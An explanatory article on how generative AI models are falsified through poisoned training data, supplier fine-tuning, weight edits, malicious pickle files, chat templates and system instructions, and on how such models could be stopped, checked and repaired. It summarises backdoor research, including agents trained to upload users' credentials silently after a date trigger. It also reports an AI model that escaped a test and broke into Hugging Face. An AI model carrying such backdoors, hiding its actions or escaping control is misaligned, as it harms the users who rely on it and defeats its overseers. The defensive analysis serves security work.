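# Stopping, checking and repairing a falsified generative AI model

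## What is a falsified model, and what would a kill switch have to do?

A falsified model is a generative AI model whose behaviour someone has changed without authorisation. The change can be made through the training data, the model's stored numbers, the files distributed with it or the instructions it runs under. *Is the risk of AI poisoning real?*, a commentary on the German IT trade site it-daily, raises the question of how an organisation's security staff can check a widely used model that turns out to be falsified and repair the damage. It proposes a "kill switch" as the answer. The piece has no byline or date, but it is probably from 2024, because it places a 2023 data-poisoning study by researchers at ETH Zurich, Google and NVIDIA in the previous year.

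One of the commentary's first examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users fed racist content in 2016. The project ended within a day, and that was a sufficient remedy because no company had built anything on Tay. But a company that uses a model to run its help desk or write its software needs the model restored, along with some reason to trust the restored version.

Falsification differs from ordinary maintenance because the change is unauthorised. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) gives the example of a team that asks its supplier to move generated code to a new internal domain. The finished model then swaps one host name for another, as the team intended. An attacker might plant the same kind of swap, and nobody could tell from the model's weights who wanted it. So a security team needs some account of what the model was supposed to do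 before it can call any behaviour falsified.

The change can also be visible to users. Banerjee, writing for the newsletter of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's compute team, uses "model subversion" for planted behaviours that "activate under certain conditions or persist across all contexts", and counts a systematic political bias among them. Users have a chance to notice a bias that shows in every answer, but conditional behaviour is harder to notice. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only under a condition its planter chose, and the trigger is the word, phrase or situation that activates it.

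### An illustrative case

Suppose thousands of companies use the same coding assistant. A developer asks it for a function that fetches an invoice from the host billing.northwind.test, and it writes correct code. If the request also contains a certain secret phrase, the assistant writes nearly the same code, but the function contacts billing.northwind.invalid instead. If that were a real host controlled by an attacker, the function could send the company's data to the attacker or load whatever the attacker had put there.

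The assistant and its customers are invented for illustration, but the behaviour is plausible, since Bulut trained small models to do this (with host names that nobody can register). A developer can also set it off without knowing the phrase. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant whose trigger is a natural phrase in a task description that a person might type by accident. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats poisoned datasets and model files as a present threat to coding agents, though known cases of real attacks are still few. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of 3.27 million public model repositories that found five malicious models.

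### What a deployed model consists of

A model in service as an assistant has up to seven parts: the weights, a tokenizer, a chat template, a configuration file, in some cases loading code, a set of system instructions, and the machines that run it. The core is the weights, the billions of numbers set by training that determine what the model outputs.

When a server starts up, it reads the configuration file first and loads the weights last. The configuration file describes the kind of network and the shapes of its tables of numbers. Transformers, a widely used software library for running open models, needs this description to build an empty network before it can load any weights, according to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026). Some newer designs have features that the file cannot describe, so their makers add Python files that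 run on the server while the model loads. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) warns that a user who permits this may give a stranger's code full access to the system.

The application puts the developer's request into a list of messages, each with a role. A system message holds the operator's standing instructions (such as "follow the company's coding style"), a user message holds the request, and assistant messages hold any earlier answers. The chat template, a small program, joins the list into one text with markers that show where each turn begins. The markers must be the ones used in the model's training. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two chat models that were made from the same base model but use different markers, and notes that the wrong markers would make either model drastically worse. The tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces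 of words, and turns each into a number.

The server runs these numbers through the weights and gets a score for every token in the vocabulary. Gemma 3 270M, the small open model in Bulut's main experiment, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens. The server picks a token with a high score, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. In the illustrative case, the backdoor acts at one of these steps, and all the code before and after that step can be flawless. The assistant has written the host name as far as "billing.northwind." At this point "test" normally has the top score, but if the secret phrase appears earlier in the text, "invalid" does.

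Several versions of the weights usually exist. Training on a huge amount of text produces a base model, which can continue a text but has had no training in conversation. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, turns the base model into a chat assistant or a coding assistant. It can change all the weights, or it can leave them as they were and train an adapter (most commonly LoRA), a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour. In an emergency, an operator can unload an adapter unless someone has already merged it into the weights, but a change to the full weights can't be removed separately. The operator can also go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one moment, if one was saved before the alteration.

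Each part shapes the output, so an assistant can be compromised even when its weights are sound. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a malicious adapter changes behaviour without changing the base weights, and that an altered tokenizer can split dangerous strings differently. The chat template may be the most exposed part, because it runs on every request and most users take it for formatting. Fogel and colleagues show that an attacker who edits only the template can insert a hidden instruction into the text whenever a trigger appears. They also describe how such a file would reach people through compressed models. The companies that train open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download and run) typically publish them at full size, and volunteers make the compressed versions that most people use. As of April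 2026, Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, held over 1.8 million files in the most popular compressed format, each containing both the weights and a template.

### How far the comparison with SolarWinds goes

it-daily likens the problem to the attack on SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software, and Iyer (2024), in *Are AI data poisoning attacks the new software supply chain attack?*, draws a similar parallel between data poisoning and attacks on software suppliers. It holds for the way the damage spreads. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes how the attackers left a program on a SolarWinds build server that checked every second whether the company was compiling its Orion product. When it was, the program swapped one source file for an altered one, waited for the build to finish and put the original back. SolarWinds then signed the result as its own, and its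 legitimate installer put the altered file on customers' machines, as CISA's *Malware Analysis Report* records. Customers who checked the signature would have found it valid.

The parallel fails at the next stage, when somebody has to work out what the attackers did. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack* shows that a few harmless-looking lines in one method of one file started a backdoor of almost 4,000 lines, all in a single class. CrowdStrike printed the attackers' source code next to code recovered from the finished product, and the two are nearly the same. This backdoor had conditions too. It shut itself down if the machine's domain name contained "solarwinds", or if the altered file was less than about two weeks old. The analysts learned this by reading the checks, although they couldn't read all of them because the attackers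 had scrambled some of the names on their list. Once someone has found lines like these, a programmer can delete them without breaking the rest of the product.

The code sat in the product for months before anyone noticed it, and deleting it did not remove intruders who had already moved into a customer's network. Still, the code was text that people could read.

A backdoor in a model's weights is a conditional rule learned in training, and no line of text states it. Microsoft's post on detecting backdoored language models calls this model poisoning and separates it from tampering with a model's code, which is ordinary malware that scanners can look for. Fine-tuning slightly changes a very large number of weights, and the rule results from many of those changes together. When Bulut compared one backdoored model with its original, traces of the word "invalid" appeared in the changes to layers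 11 through 17 of an 18-layer model. Microsoft also found that fragments of a trigger often activate a language model's backdoor, whereas a software backdoor tests for an exact string. An engineer who suspects a group of weights cannot simply delete them, because the same weights help produce the model's ordinary answers.

Two results from November 2026 show that weights can be partly read, despite the common claim that nobody can read them. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, planted a backdoor in a model of eight billion parameters by changing about ten neurons, the small units of calculation that the weights connect. A behaviour can therefore be confined to a small part of a model, and anyone who compares the file with the original can see the change. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is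 Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) takes the difference between a suspect model and a trusted earlier version, measures it against the differences that harmless fine-tuning makes, and ranks every token in the vocabulary. The top token is often part of the trigger.

Both depend on having a sound version to compare with. A team that has lost its last good copy has little more than the weights to work from, and nobody can yet read a model's behaviour from its weights the way an analyst reads decompiled code. If the attacker changed the chat template or the loading code instead, repair is easier, because those are programs and the kind of clean-up used after the SolarWinds attack applies to them almost unchanged.

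### Four jobs

The commentary borrows the term "kill switch" from factories and chemical plants, where a switch halts a process before it does irreparable harm. Its version for AI would tie a model to thousands of machine identities, the credentials by which machines recognise one another, and revoke them if the model went wrong. Others in the industry use the term similarly. In ITPro's *AI needs 'kill switch' and open source influence to remain safe*, Kevin Bocek of Venafi, which sells machine identity management, describes identity controls that could cut illegitimate connections to a model or shut a system down. In Venafi's *The Generative AI Identity Crisis*, he asks for a "big red button" like the switches that turn off the gas and the electricity.

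The gas switch is a fair comparison, perhaps fairer than Bocek intended. Closing the valve makes the house safe for the moment. It doesn't find the leak or mend the pipe, and nobody would open the valve again on the strength of having closed it. The commentary's question was how to check a falsified model and repair the damage, and the switch it proposes does neither. An answer to the question would have to cover four jobs:

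1. Stop the model. Every copy of the coding assistant has to cease writing code, including copies on machines that its maker does not own. Stopping does nothing about code the assistant has already written, which may sit in customers' products and go on contacting the wrong host.
2. Check it. Staff have to find out whether the files in service are the ones somebody approved, and also whether the approved files were sound to begin with. SolarWinds' customers had the approved file.
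3. Restore it or repair it. Restoring means rollback, the replacement of the model in service with an earlier version. Repair means changing the altered weights so that the planted behaviour is gone and the useful abilities remain.
4. Confirm the result. Someone has to show customers, and perhaps a regulator, that the assistant now in service is fit to use. The usual tests are weak evidence here. A test reveals the redirect only if its input happens to contain the secret phrase, so the falsified assistant would have passed them too.

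Reinstalling last month's version of a falsified model works only if the alteration is less than a month old. If the poisoned examples went into the training data two versions earlier, last month's version also contains the backdoor, and it will still pass the tests. A team with thousands of customers waiting will be tempted to go straight from stopping the model to reinstalling the older version, without checking it first.

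## Where can a model be altered, and what traces does each route leave?

Where the attacker got in determines how far back a team has to look and which records it has to check. An attacker can reach the coding assistant through its training data, the supplier that fine-tuned it, the stored weights, the files distributed with them, its standing instructions or the machines that run it. Most of these routes require a break-in, an accomplice or a victim who downloads the wrong file, but an attacker can sometimes poison the training data just by publishing something on the web.

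### Training data

Base models learn largely from text and images that strangers have put online, so an attacker need not go anywhere near the company that trains the model. The attacker does have to get particular material into a particular dataset, and researchers long took for granted that this was possible. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, tested the assumption on ten datasets. (Theirs is the study that it-daily uses as its example of poisoning.)

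Two of the ten, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, are lists of web addresses of pictures, each with a caption. The pictures stay on their original websites, because copying them would raise problems of storage, privacy and copyright. Anyone training on a list must download the pictures, often years after the maintainers compiled it, by which time some of the domain names have lapsed. An attacker can buy a lapsed domain and put a different picture at the old address, and every later download will include it. The paper calls this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the downloader see different things. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of either dataset, or about 40,000 pictures in LAION-400M.

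Carlini and colleagues bought some of the domains, served only error messages from them, and counted more than 800 downloads over six months that they could have poisoned. They then tried the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, so nobody else used the poisoned data. Replacing 1,000 pictures was enough to make the resulting model misclassify a chosen image, with a success rate of 60%.

If the list included a hash for every picture, a downloader could detect a swap, but would also reject pictures that had changed for harmless reasons. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. Websites resize and re-encode their pictures all the time. Within about five months of LAION-400M's release, some 175 million of its roughly 400 million pictures had changed, and a check of a sample of the affected domains found nothing malicious. A downloader who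 required matching hashes would have had to discard all 175 million.

The paper's other attack uses Wikipedia, which publishes official snapshots of all its articles for people who want to train on them. The snapshot process visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can make a malicious edit shortly before an article is copied. Editors may revert the edit minutes later, but the snapshot keeps it. A hash check won't reveal the edit, because the poisoned text is in the official copy, but Wikipedia's edit history normally still shows who changed what, and when.

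### How much poison does a language model need?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were designed to plant a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents, which made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, but not with 100. Researchers used to express the amount of poison as a share of the training data, which made large models look safer because even 0.1% of an enormous corpus is more text than most attackers could place.

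The same held when Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour.

So a bigger clean dataset gives little protection. But 250 web pages might not be enough to plant the host-name redirect in a commercial coding assistant, because gibberish is about the simplest behaviour one could plant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives later fine-tuning. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about planting complex data-theft behaviour in a frontier model.

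*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a follow-up from October 2026, comes closer to the illustrative case. Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned the text from which they trained three small base models, then used clean data to turn each into an agent, a model whose output a computer executes as commands. The planted behaviour was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. The trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, which a user at that company might type during ordinary work. The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each test request and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. By this generous measure (an attacker needs only one success), the attack worked on 13% of requests in the smallest model, 52% in the middle one and 93% in the largest, which had 4 billion parameters.

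But the poison made up 0.1% of the training text, or about half a million documents by the paper's own ratio. With only 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the attack succeeded 1.4% of the time in the largest model, compared with 20% for the same trigger at the full amount. These are single training runs, so the exact numbers mean little. Still, getting a model to produce a dangerous command seems to take far more poison than getting it to produce gibberish.

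In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied whether outsiders could poison training data through public comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of a sample of crawled web pages, inserted poison into saved copies of those pages, and ran the copies through the filters that model makers use. Overall, an attempt on a random page had about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training set. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is feasible with automated posting. Placing half a million documents would take attempts on hundreds of millions of pages.

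The two studies found opposite effects of model size. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another, and their larger models kept less of it after clean fine-tuning. Under 15% of the effect remained at 709 million parameters, against about 40% at 65 million. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of a planted backdoor. Their models were larger than Graf's, and their backdoor was a fixed response to a trigger, so either difference might explain the conflicting results. Nobody has published a test at the size of a current commercial model.

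The best evidence for an investigator is the poisoned documents themselves, if the model's maker kept a copy of the training data, since the web pages may have changed again. These documents are hard to find because the more effective of Hu and colleagues' two kinds of poison reads like ordinary technical prose, such as a note describing a routine software fix. Ability tests don't reveal the poisoning either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean one 58.3%. The model itself may hold some evidence. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) got backdoored models to reproduce some of the examples that had poisoned them, though those models had learned the backdoor in fine-tuning rather than from the original training data. Poison in the original training data also makes recovery harder, because it can reach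 every checkpoint the maker saves from then on.

### Fine-tuning by a supplier

A company that buys a fine-tuned model trusts the supplier, the supplier's staff and whoever provided the training examples. Any of them could plant the redirect, and the supplier has full control over the training.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) acted as a dishonest publisher in *SilentCall*. They fine-tuned two open-weight models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, on pairs of conversations that were identical except that the poisoned copy had a system date in 2026 and an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials. The fine-tuned agents did their normal work, and when the date reached 2026 they added the upload on at least 99.6% of requests. In the main test their replies never mentioned it. Nobody had trained them to conceal it; the replies in the poisoned examples came from the clean conversations,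 which contained no upload.

Across 161 training runs on the smaller model, no attempt to implant a backdoor succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common at about 1,000. As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models uploaded credentials even without the trigger, which makes them easier to catch.

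The training loss in the supplier's records, the usual measure of how well a run is going, is useless for detecting an alteration. Four runs with the same data ended with almost identical losses, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The set of training examples would be much better evidence, provided the supplier hands over the real one. Without it, a customer who has the model from before the fine-tuning can compare the two sets of weights. The customer can also watch what the agent does. A monitor that inspected every command before it ran caught all the uploads and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands, though every upload in that test was identical. If an assistant only writes code, the evidence is in that code, and somebody has to notice the wrong host name.

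Adapters are a convenient way to carry out this kind of attack. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes giving five open-weight models a hidden behaviour with a single LoRA adapter each. An operator can unload an adapter that is kept separate from the base model, but inspecting the adapter may not reveal a backdoor. Bulut's method of inspecting weight changes flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters.

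A comparison with the original is also less informative when the model is a derivative, because a difference is expected. Derivatives are made from another model by fine-tuning, merging, compression or training on its outputs. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the original's tendency to refuse requests. All of them differ from their originals on purpose, so a changed hash is expected and doesn't show whether the uploader added anything else.

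### The weight file

An attacker who can overwrite the stored weights doesn't need to influence any training. They might get access through a stolen password for a company's file storage or its account on a public hub, or through an intrusion into the hub itself, such as the one at Hugging Face in July 2026. The simplest attack is to replace the whole file with a backdoored version. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that small direct edits also work and need no retraining.

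Altering the stored model file leaves the clearest trace. Any change to the file changes its hash, and the storage system's logs may show who wrote to it and when. The check needs a hash taken before the attack and kept somewhere the attacker could not reach. If the hash was taken after the alteration, it will match the altered file, just as SolarWinds' signature was valid on updates that had been compromised before signing.

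### The files around the weights

Some model files can run code on the machine that loads them because they use pickle, a storage method that comes with the programming language Python. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that pickle saves an object as a small program that can rebuild it, and that opening the file runs this program. PyTorch, one of the main software libraries for building models, uses pickle inside its own file format. An attacker can add other instructions to the program, and they will run before the model answers any questions.

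JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* describes a model on Hugging Face, a public hub, whose pickle file gave the attacker a shell (a command line) on the victim's machine. JFrog flagged around 100 worrying models in all, although *Some Models Pose Security Risk* notes that other security researchers may have uploaded some of them. Hugging Face scans for such files, but Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* reports two that got through, probably because they were compressed in an unusual format. ReversingLabs, which found them, thought they looked more like a trial of the technique than an attack.

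The "backdoor" in JFrog's title is hidden code that attacks the computer, rather than a backdoor in the model's weights, so the model's answers may still be sound. The code leaves the same kinds of evidence as other malware: instructions in the file that an analyst can read, and unexpected network connections from the machine that opened it. As with SolarWinds, deleting the file does not remove an attacker who already has access.

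A chat template can alter a model's answers. Fogel and colleagues did this by adding fewer than ten lines to templates that can run to hundreds. In tests on 18 models, the trigger reduced average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%, and they measured no loss without it. They also uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face and later removed them. The hub's scanners raised no warning because they look for malware, and a template contains only ordinary text handling.

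All of this is laboratory work. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* says that earlier research on poisoned templates did not show a widespread exploit either. A poisoned template is also the easiest alteration to find. Comparing it line by line with the template the model's maker published will show the extra lines. But many organisations edit their templates for good reasons, so somebody has to read the differences and judge them. A hash of the whole file is less useful, because the volunteers' compressed files differ from the maker's originals even without tampering.

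### System instructions

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. According to xAI, at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, somebody changed the instructions of the Grok bot on the social network X without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change and admitted that it had circumvented the company's review process. This is xAI's own account, and The Decoder (2025) points out that the company had given a similar explanation for an incident that February.

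If the account is right, nobody changed the weights, so every hash of the model would have matched all day and an inspection of the weights would have found nothing wrong. The evidence was in the record of changes to the prompt, and the repair was to restore the old text.

Users noticed quickly because the instruction showed up in answers to unrelated questions. An instruction that took effect only under certain conditions would have been much harder to notice. xAI promised more checks on employees' changes and said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site where the public can review every change, according to IT-Online. Outsiders can read the approved text there, but they cannot confirm that xAI's servers are using it.

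### The machines

Whoever controls a server can make it load a different model or add instructions to every request, and the approved files on disk may be unchanged. An attacker can also alter the weights after the model has loaded by inducing faults in the computer's memory. The DeepVenom study, listed in the bibliography of *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), is an example of research on this method.

A hash of the stored file does not reveal a substituted model or a fault in the weights in memory. Attestation, signed evidence from the hardware about which software and files it has loaded, can expose a substituted model but not a fault that occurs after loading. To detect such a fault, the operator would have to compare the weights in memory with the file. Restarting the server from a sound file removes both the fault and the evidence of it.

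| Route | Access needed | What changes | Evidence that remains | Check that could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Ability to edit or buy web pages that a dataset includes | Weights, from the first training run on | Poisoned documents, if the maker kept the data; edit histories | Hashes of the data at collection; search of the kept data |
| Fine-tuning by a supplier | Control of the supplier or its examples | Weights or an adapter | Training examples; difference from the earlier model; log of the agent's actions | Comparison with the earlier model; monitoring of actions |
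| Weight file | Permission to write to storage or a hub account | Stored weights | Changed hash; storage logs | Hash taken before the attack |
| Code in model files | Ability to publish a file that others load | The computer that loads it | Readable instructions; network connections | Malware scan; file formats that hold no code |
| Chat template | Ability to publish a modified copy | The text that reaches the model | Extra lines in the template | Comparison with the maker's template |
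| System instructions | Access to the operator's prompt | The text that reaches the model | Change history; odd answers | Review of every change |
| Machines | Control of the server, or a way to disturb its memory | What the server loads, or weights in memory | Server logs; for memory faults, possibly nothing after a restart | Attestation; comparison of memory with the file |

### Has anyone found a backdoor in a widely used model?

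As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a backdoor in the weights of a widely used model. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* likewise reports no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a popular open-source model. The Grok change and the malicious files on Hugging Face were real incidents, but neither involved a backdoor in weights. Researchers created all the weight backdoors described above.

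Carlini and colleagues looked for real uses of their attack by searching two datasets for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. They found one, whose new owner returned an advertisement for every request.

This is somewhat reassuring, but less than it would be for ordinary malware, because a backdoored model can pass the usual tests, so one could be in wide use without anyone noticing.

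Suspected tampering is also hard to confirm or rule out. In October 2026, a Qwen model made by the Chinese company Alibaba tried to upload something to a server in Beijing, and many people wondered whether it had a backdoor. Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) describes replaying that moment 64 times to find out what had happened. The attempted upload alone doesn't prove there was a backdoor, because an agent that has misunderstood its task can also send data to the wrong place.

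## How can a widely used model be stopped, and which copies are out of reach?

If a model does something like the Qwen upload, its operator has to decide whether to stop it while nobody yet knows if it has a backdoor. That decision is easier if the stop can be partial and reversible. A company that runs a model on its own servers can stop it this way because every request passes through machines it controls. Once other people have downloaded the weights, the model's maker cannot stop their copies.

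### What a provider can switch off

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) presents an incident plan for companies that host their own models and sorts the available measures into five types. The table applies each type to the coding assistant with the hidden host-name redirect.

| Type of correction | Examples | Effect on the falsified assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Block an account; admit only listed customers | Protects the customers who lose access |
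| Access frequency limits | Cap the number of requests, users or applications | Slows the flow of bad code, and of good code equally |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter outputs; withdraw fine-tuning; limit autonomous action | Blocks the wrong host name, once somebody knows what it is |
| Use case restrictions | Ban high-stakes uses; cut the model off from tools | Prevents an agent from running commands, though it can still write them |
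| Shutdown | Withdraw one or more versions; cut the power; destroy the model; forbid its return until an independent review | Ends all new output from hosted copies |

O'Brien and colleagues were mainly thinking of misuse and dangerous abilities, and some of these measures work poorly against tampering. Blocking an account makes sense when its owner is designing a pathogen, but a developer who types the secret phrase by accident is a victim. Output filters are also a poor fit, because nobody knows what to filter until someone has found the backdoor.

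A company can withdraw earlier versions of a model along with the current one if it doesn't know whether going back would solve the problem, as is usually the case after someone has poisoned the training data. Destroying the model would destroy evidence, and even cutting the power can do so if the fault exists only in a server's memory.

The plan has four stages:

1. Preparation. The company lists possible threats, sets the thresholds for acting, agrees on fallbacks with its customers and writes down who may do what.
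2. Monitoring and analysis. Staff test the model in service, watch its inputs and outputs, collect reports from users and sort real incidents from false alarms.
3. Execution. The response team first contains the incident, so that it does no further damage, and then works on the cause. It also alerts the authorities and moves critical customers to their fallbacks.
4. Recovery and follow-up. The company tests the repaired model, ideally with outsiders, before restoring service. It informs customers and works out why its earlier checks missed the problem.

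Most of this comes from ordinary cybersecurity practice and would also work for a falsified model. It has the least detail on repair. O'Brien and colleagues list further training and "concept erasure" as ways to remove a dangerous ability, but they don't examine how well either works.

### Who decides, and what customers fall back on

Nuclear reactors, stock exchanges and elevators all have emergency shutdowns, some of which are automatic. O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic measures where a person would be too slow, and manual ones for problems that nobody anticipated. They leave it to each company to decide who has the authority to act, but ask it to do so in advance and to plan for when senior people are unavailable.

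In one invented case, a model starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions. The service automatically shuts down for most customers once users have marked more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. By 5 a.m. the security staff suspect a hack. The chief executive is asleep, so the shift leader consults the written plan and shuts the whole model down.

The falsified coding assistant would never trip that 3% limit, because its code works and developers would rate it highly. A person would have to stop it, probably after a customer noticed a strange host name. This is a reason to let quite junior staff stop a model. O'Brien and colleagues mention Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on the production line stop production, and Amazon's version, which lets customer service agents pull a defective product from sale.

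Customers need something to use while the model is stopped. The options in the plan are continued access for a short list of critical customers, an earlier model, ordinary software, or people doing the work by hand. Software developers can write their own code for a week, but a service that handles emergency calls may not be able to go that long without the model. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require fallback plans in safety-critical uses and to let the provider interrupt service. Without an exception to its uptime guarantees, a provider would be under pressure to bring a dangerous model back early.

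An earlier model is the most convenient fallback, but it also calls for the most caution because it may have the same fault. The company in the invented case refuses to switch to any of its earlier models until it has found out whether they behave the same way.

### A real stop

In June 2026 Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 out of service for almost three weeks, after the US government learned of a way around the model's safeguards and responded with export controls. Nobody had tampered with the model, but the episode shows what happens when a company has to stop one that is widely used.

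The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced the suspension late that night. Anthropic's other models stayed in service.

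Stopping a hosted model can take only hours. Cutting off only the users who should lose access is harder, because the provider can separate users only by what it already knows about them. The maker of the coding assistant would have a similar difficulty if only some customers had received the falsified version and it had kept no record of which ones.

The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, with access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds still to follow. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers that request instead. Anthropic admits that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

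### Revoking a model's identities

The kill switch that it-daily proposes would revoke a model's machine identities. In *Why a machine identity “kill switch” is needed*, the idea's best-known advocate, Kevin Bocek of Venafi, compares this to taking away a passport. Some of the identities he describes would be code-signing identities, for verifying what the model produces. Others would use TLS, the standard protection for internet connections, or SPIFFE, a standard for identifying programs in a cloud.

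Suppose a customer's programming tool connects to the server that runs the coding assistant. The server presents a certificate, a small file in which a trusted authority vouches for the server's cryptographic key, and proves that it holds the matching secret key. The tool checks the authority's signature and the expiry date. If its administrators have turned on revocation checking, the tool also checks whether the authority has revoked the certificate, and refuses the connection if it has. The server can require the same proof from the tool, and every database or other service that the assistant uses can require it from the assistant. If the operator revokes all the assistant's certificates and every one of these machines checks for revocation, the assistant can't receive requests or act on anything.

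Unmitigated Risk's *From Years to Seconds* points out that some cloud programs may exist only long enough to do one task, and that their credentials expire before anyone would revoke them. An operator stops such a program by refusing to issue new credentials and waiting for the old ones to expire.

The method would let an operator cut the assistant off from customers but leave it connected to the investigators' machines. ITPro describes a version that would authenticate every call to a model, so a company could cut off an intruder without disturbing anyone else. Bocek also wants to use identities to trace what a model did while it was compromised. That record would help the assistant's maker list the code the assistant wrote during that time.

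But revocation would not find or remove the redirect in the assistant's weights. It also would not stop the code already in customers' products, which runs under the customers' own valid credentials. Bocek says the switch would have to kill anything dangerous the model had generated, but somebody would first have to work out which code was dangerous, and a certificate can't help with that.

In TechHQ's *AI, cybersecurity, and the role of the big red button*, Bocek argues that a large language model is "just code" and that companies can therefore apply the kill switches they already know. This is reasonable for starting and stopping a model, but not for inspecting one. Bocek also suggests that identities could establish whether a model is "good or bad". A credential can establish who vouched for a machine or a file, but that party may be wrong. SolarWinds vouched for its own compromised update,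 and a supplier could unknowingly vouch for a poisoned model.

Venafi sold identity management, so it had a commercial reason to present that as the answer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Kevin Bocek* describes Venafi as a CyberArk company, and David Higgins, a CyberArk director, makes the same proposal in Information Age's *Why AI needs a kill switch*. Still, a company that already manages its machines' certificates has a quick way to isolate a model, and it should probably know how to use it.

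The switch also needs protection. TU Berlin's *The Kill Switch* (2025), which covers IT systems and smart devices in general, warns that outsiders who gained access to a switch could use it for sabotage or blackmail. It recommends that the operator normally hold the switch, that authorities be able to order a shutdown in some cases, and that manufacturers have no such power once a device is in use. With a hosted model, the manufacturer and the operator are often the same company. If a bank runs a model on its own servers, the bank would hold the switch under this advice.

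### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would require the largest AI services to have an off switch. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), gives reasons that have little to do with poisoned models. It cites an OpenAI model that escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, and the government's "awkward" use of an export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

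The *AI Kill Switch Act*, in the text on Lieu's website as of 13 July, would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days after enactment to write the rules. Each covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it.

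To be covered, a system must have been developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The maker of the coding assistant would reach $500 million with 5,000 customers paying $100,000 each. A company that only publishes weights for download would probably not qualify, although the phrase "other similar mechanism" could arguably include downloads.

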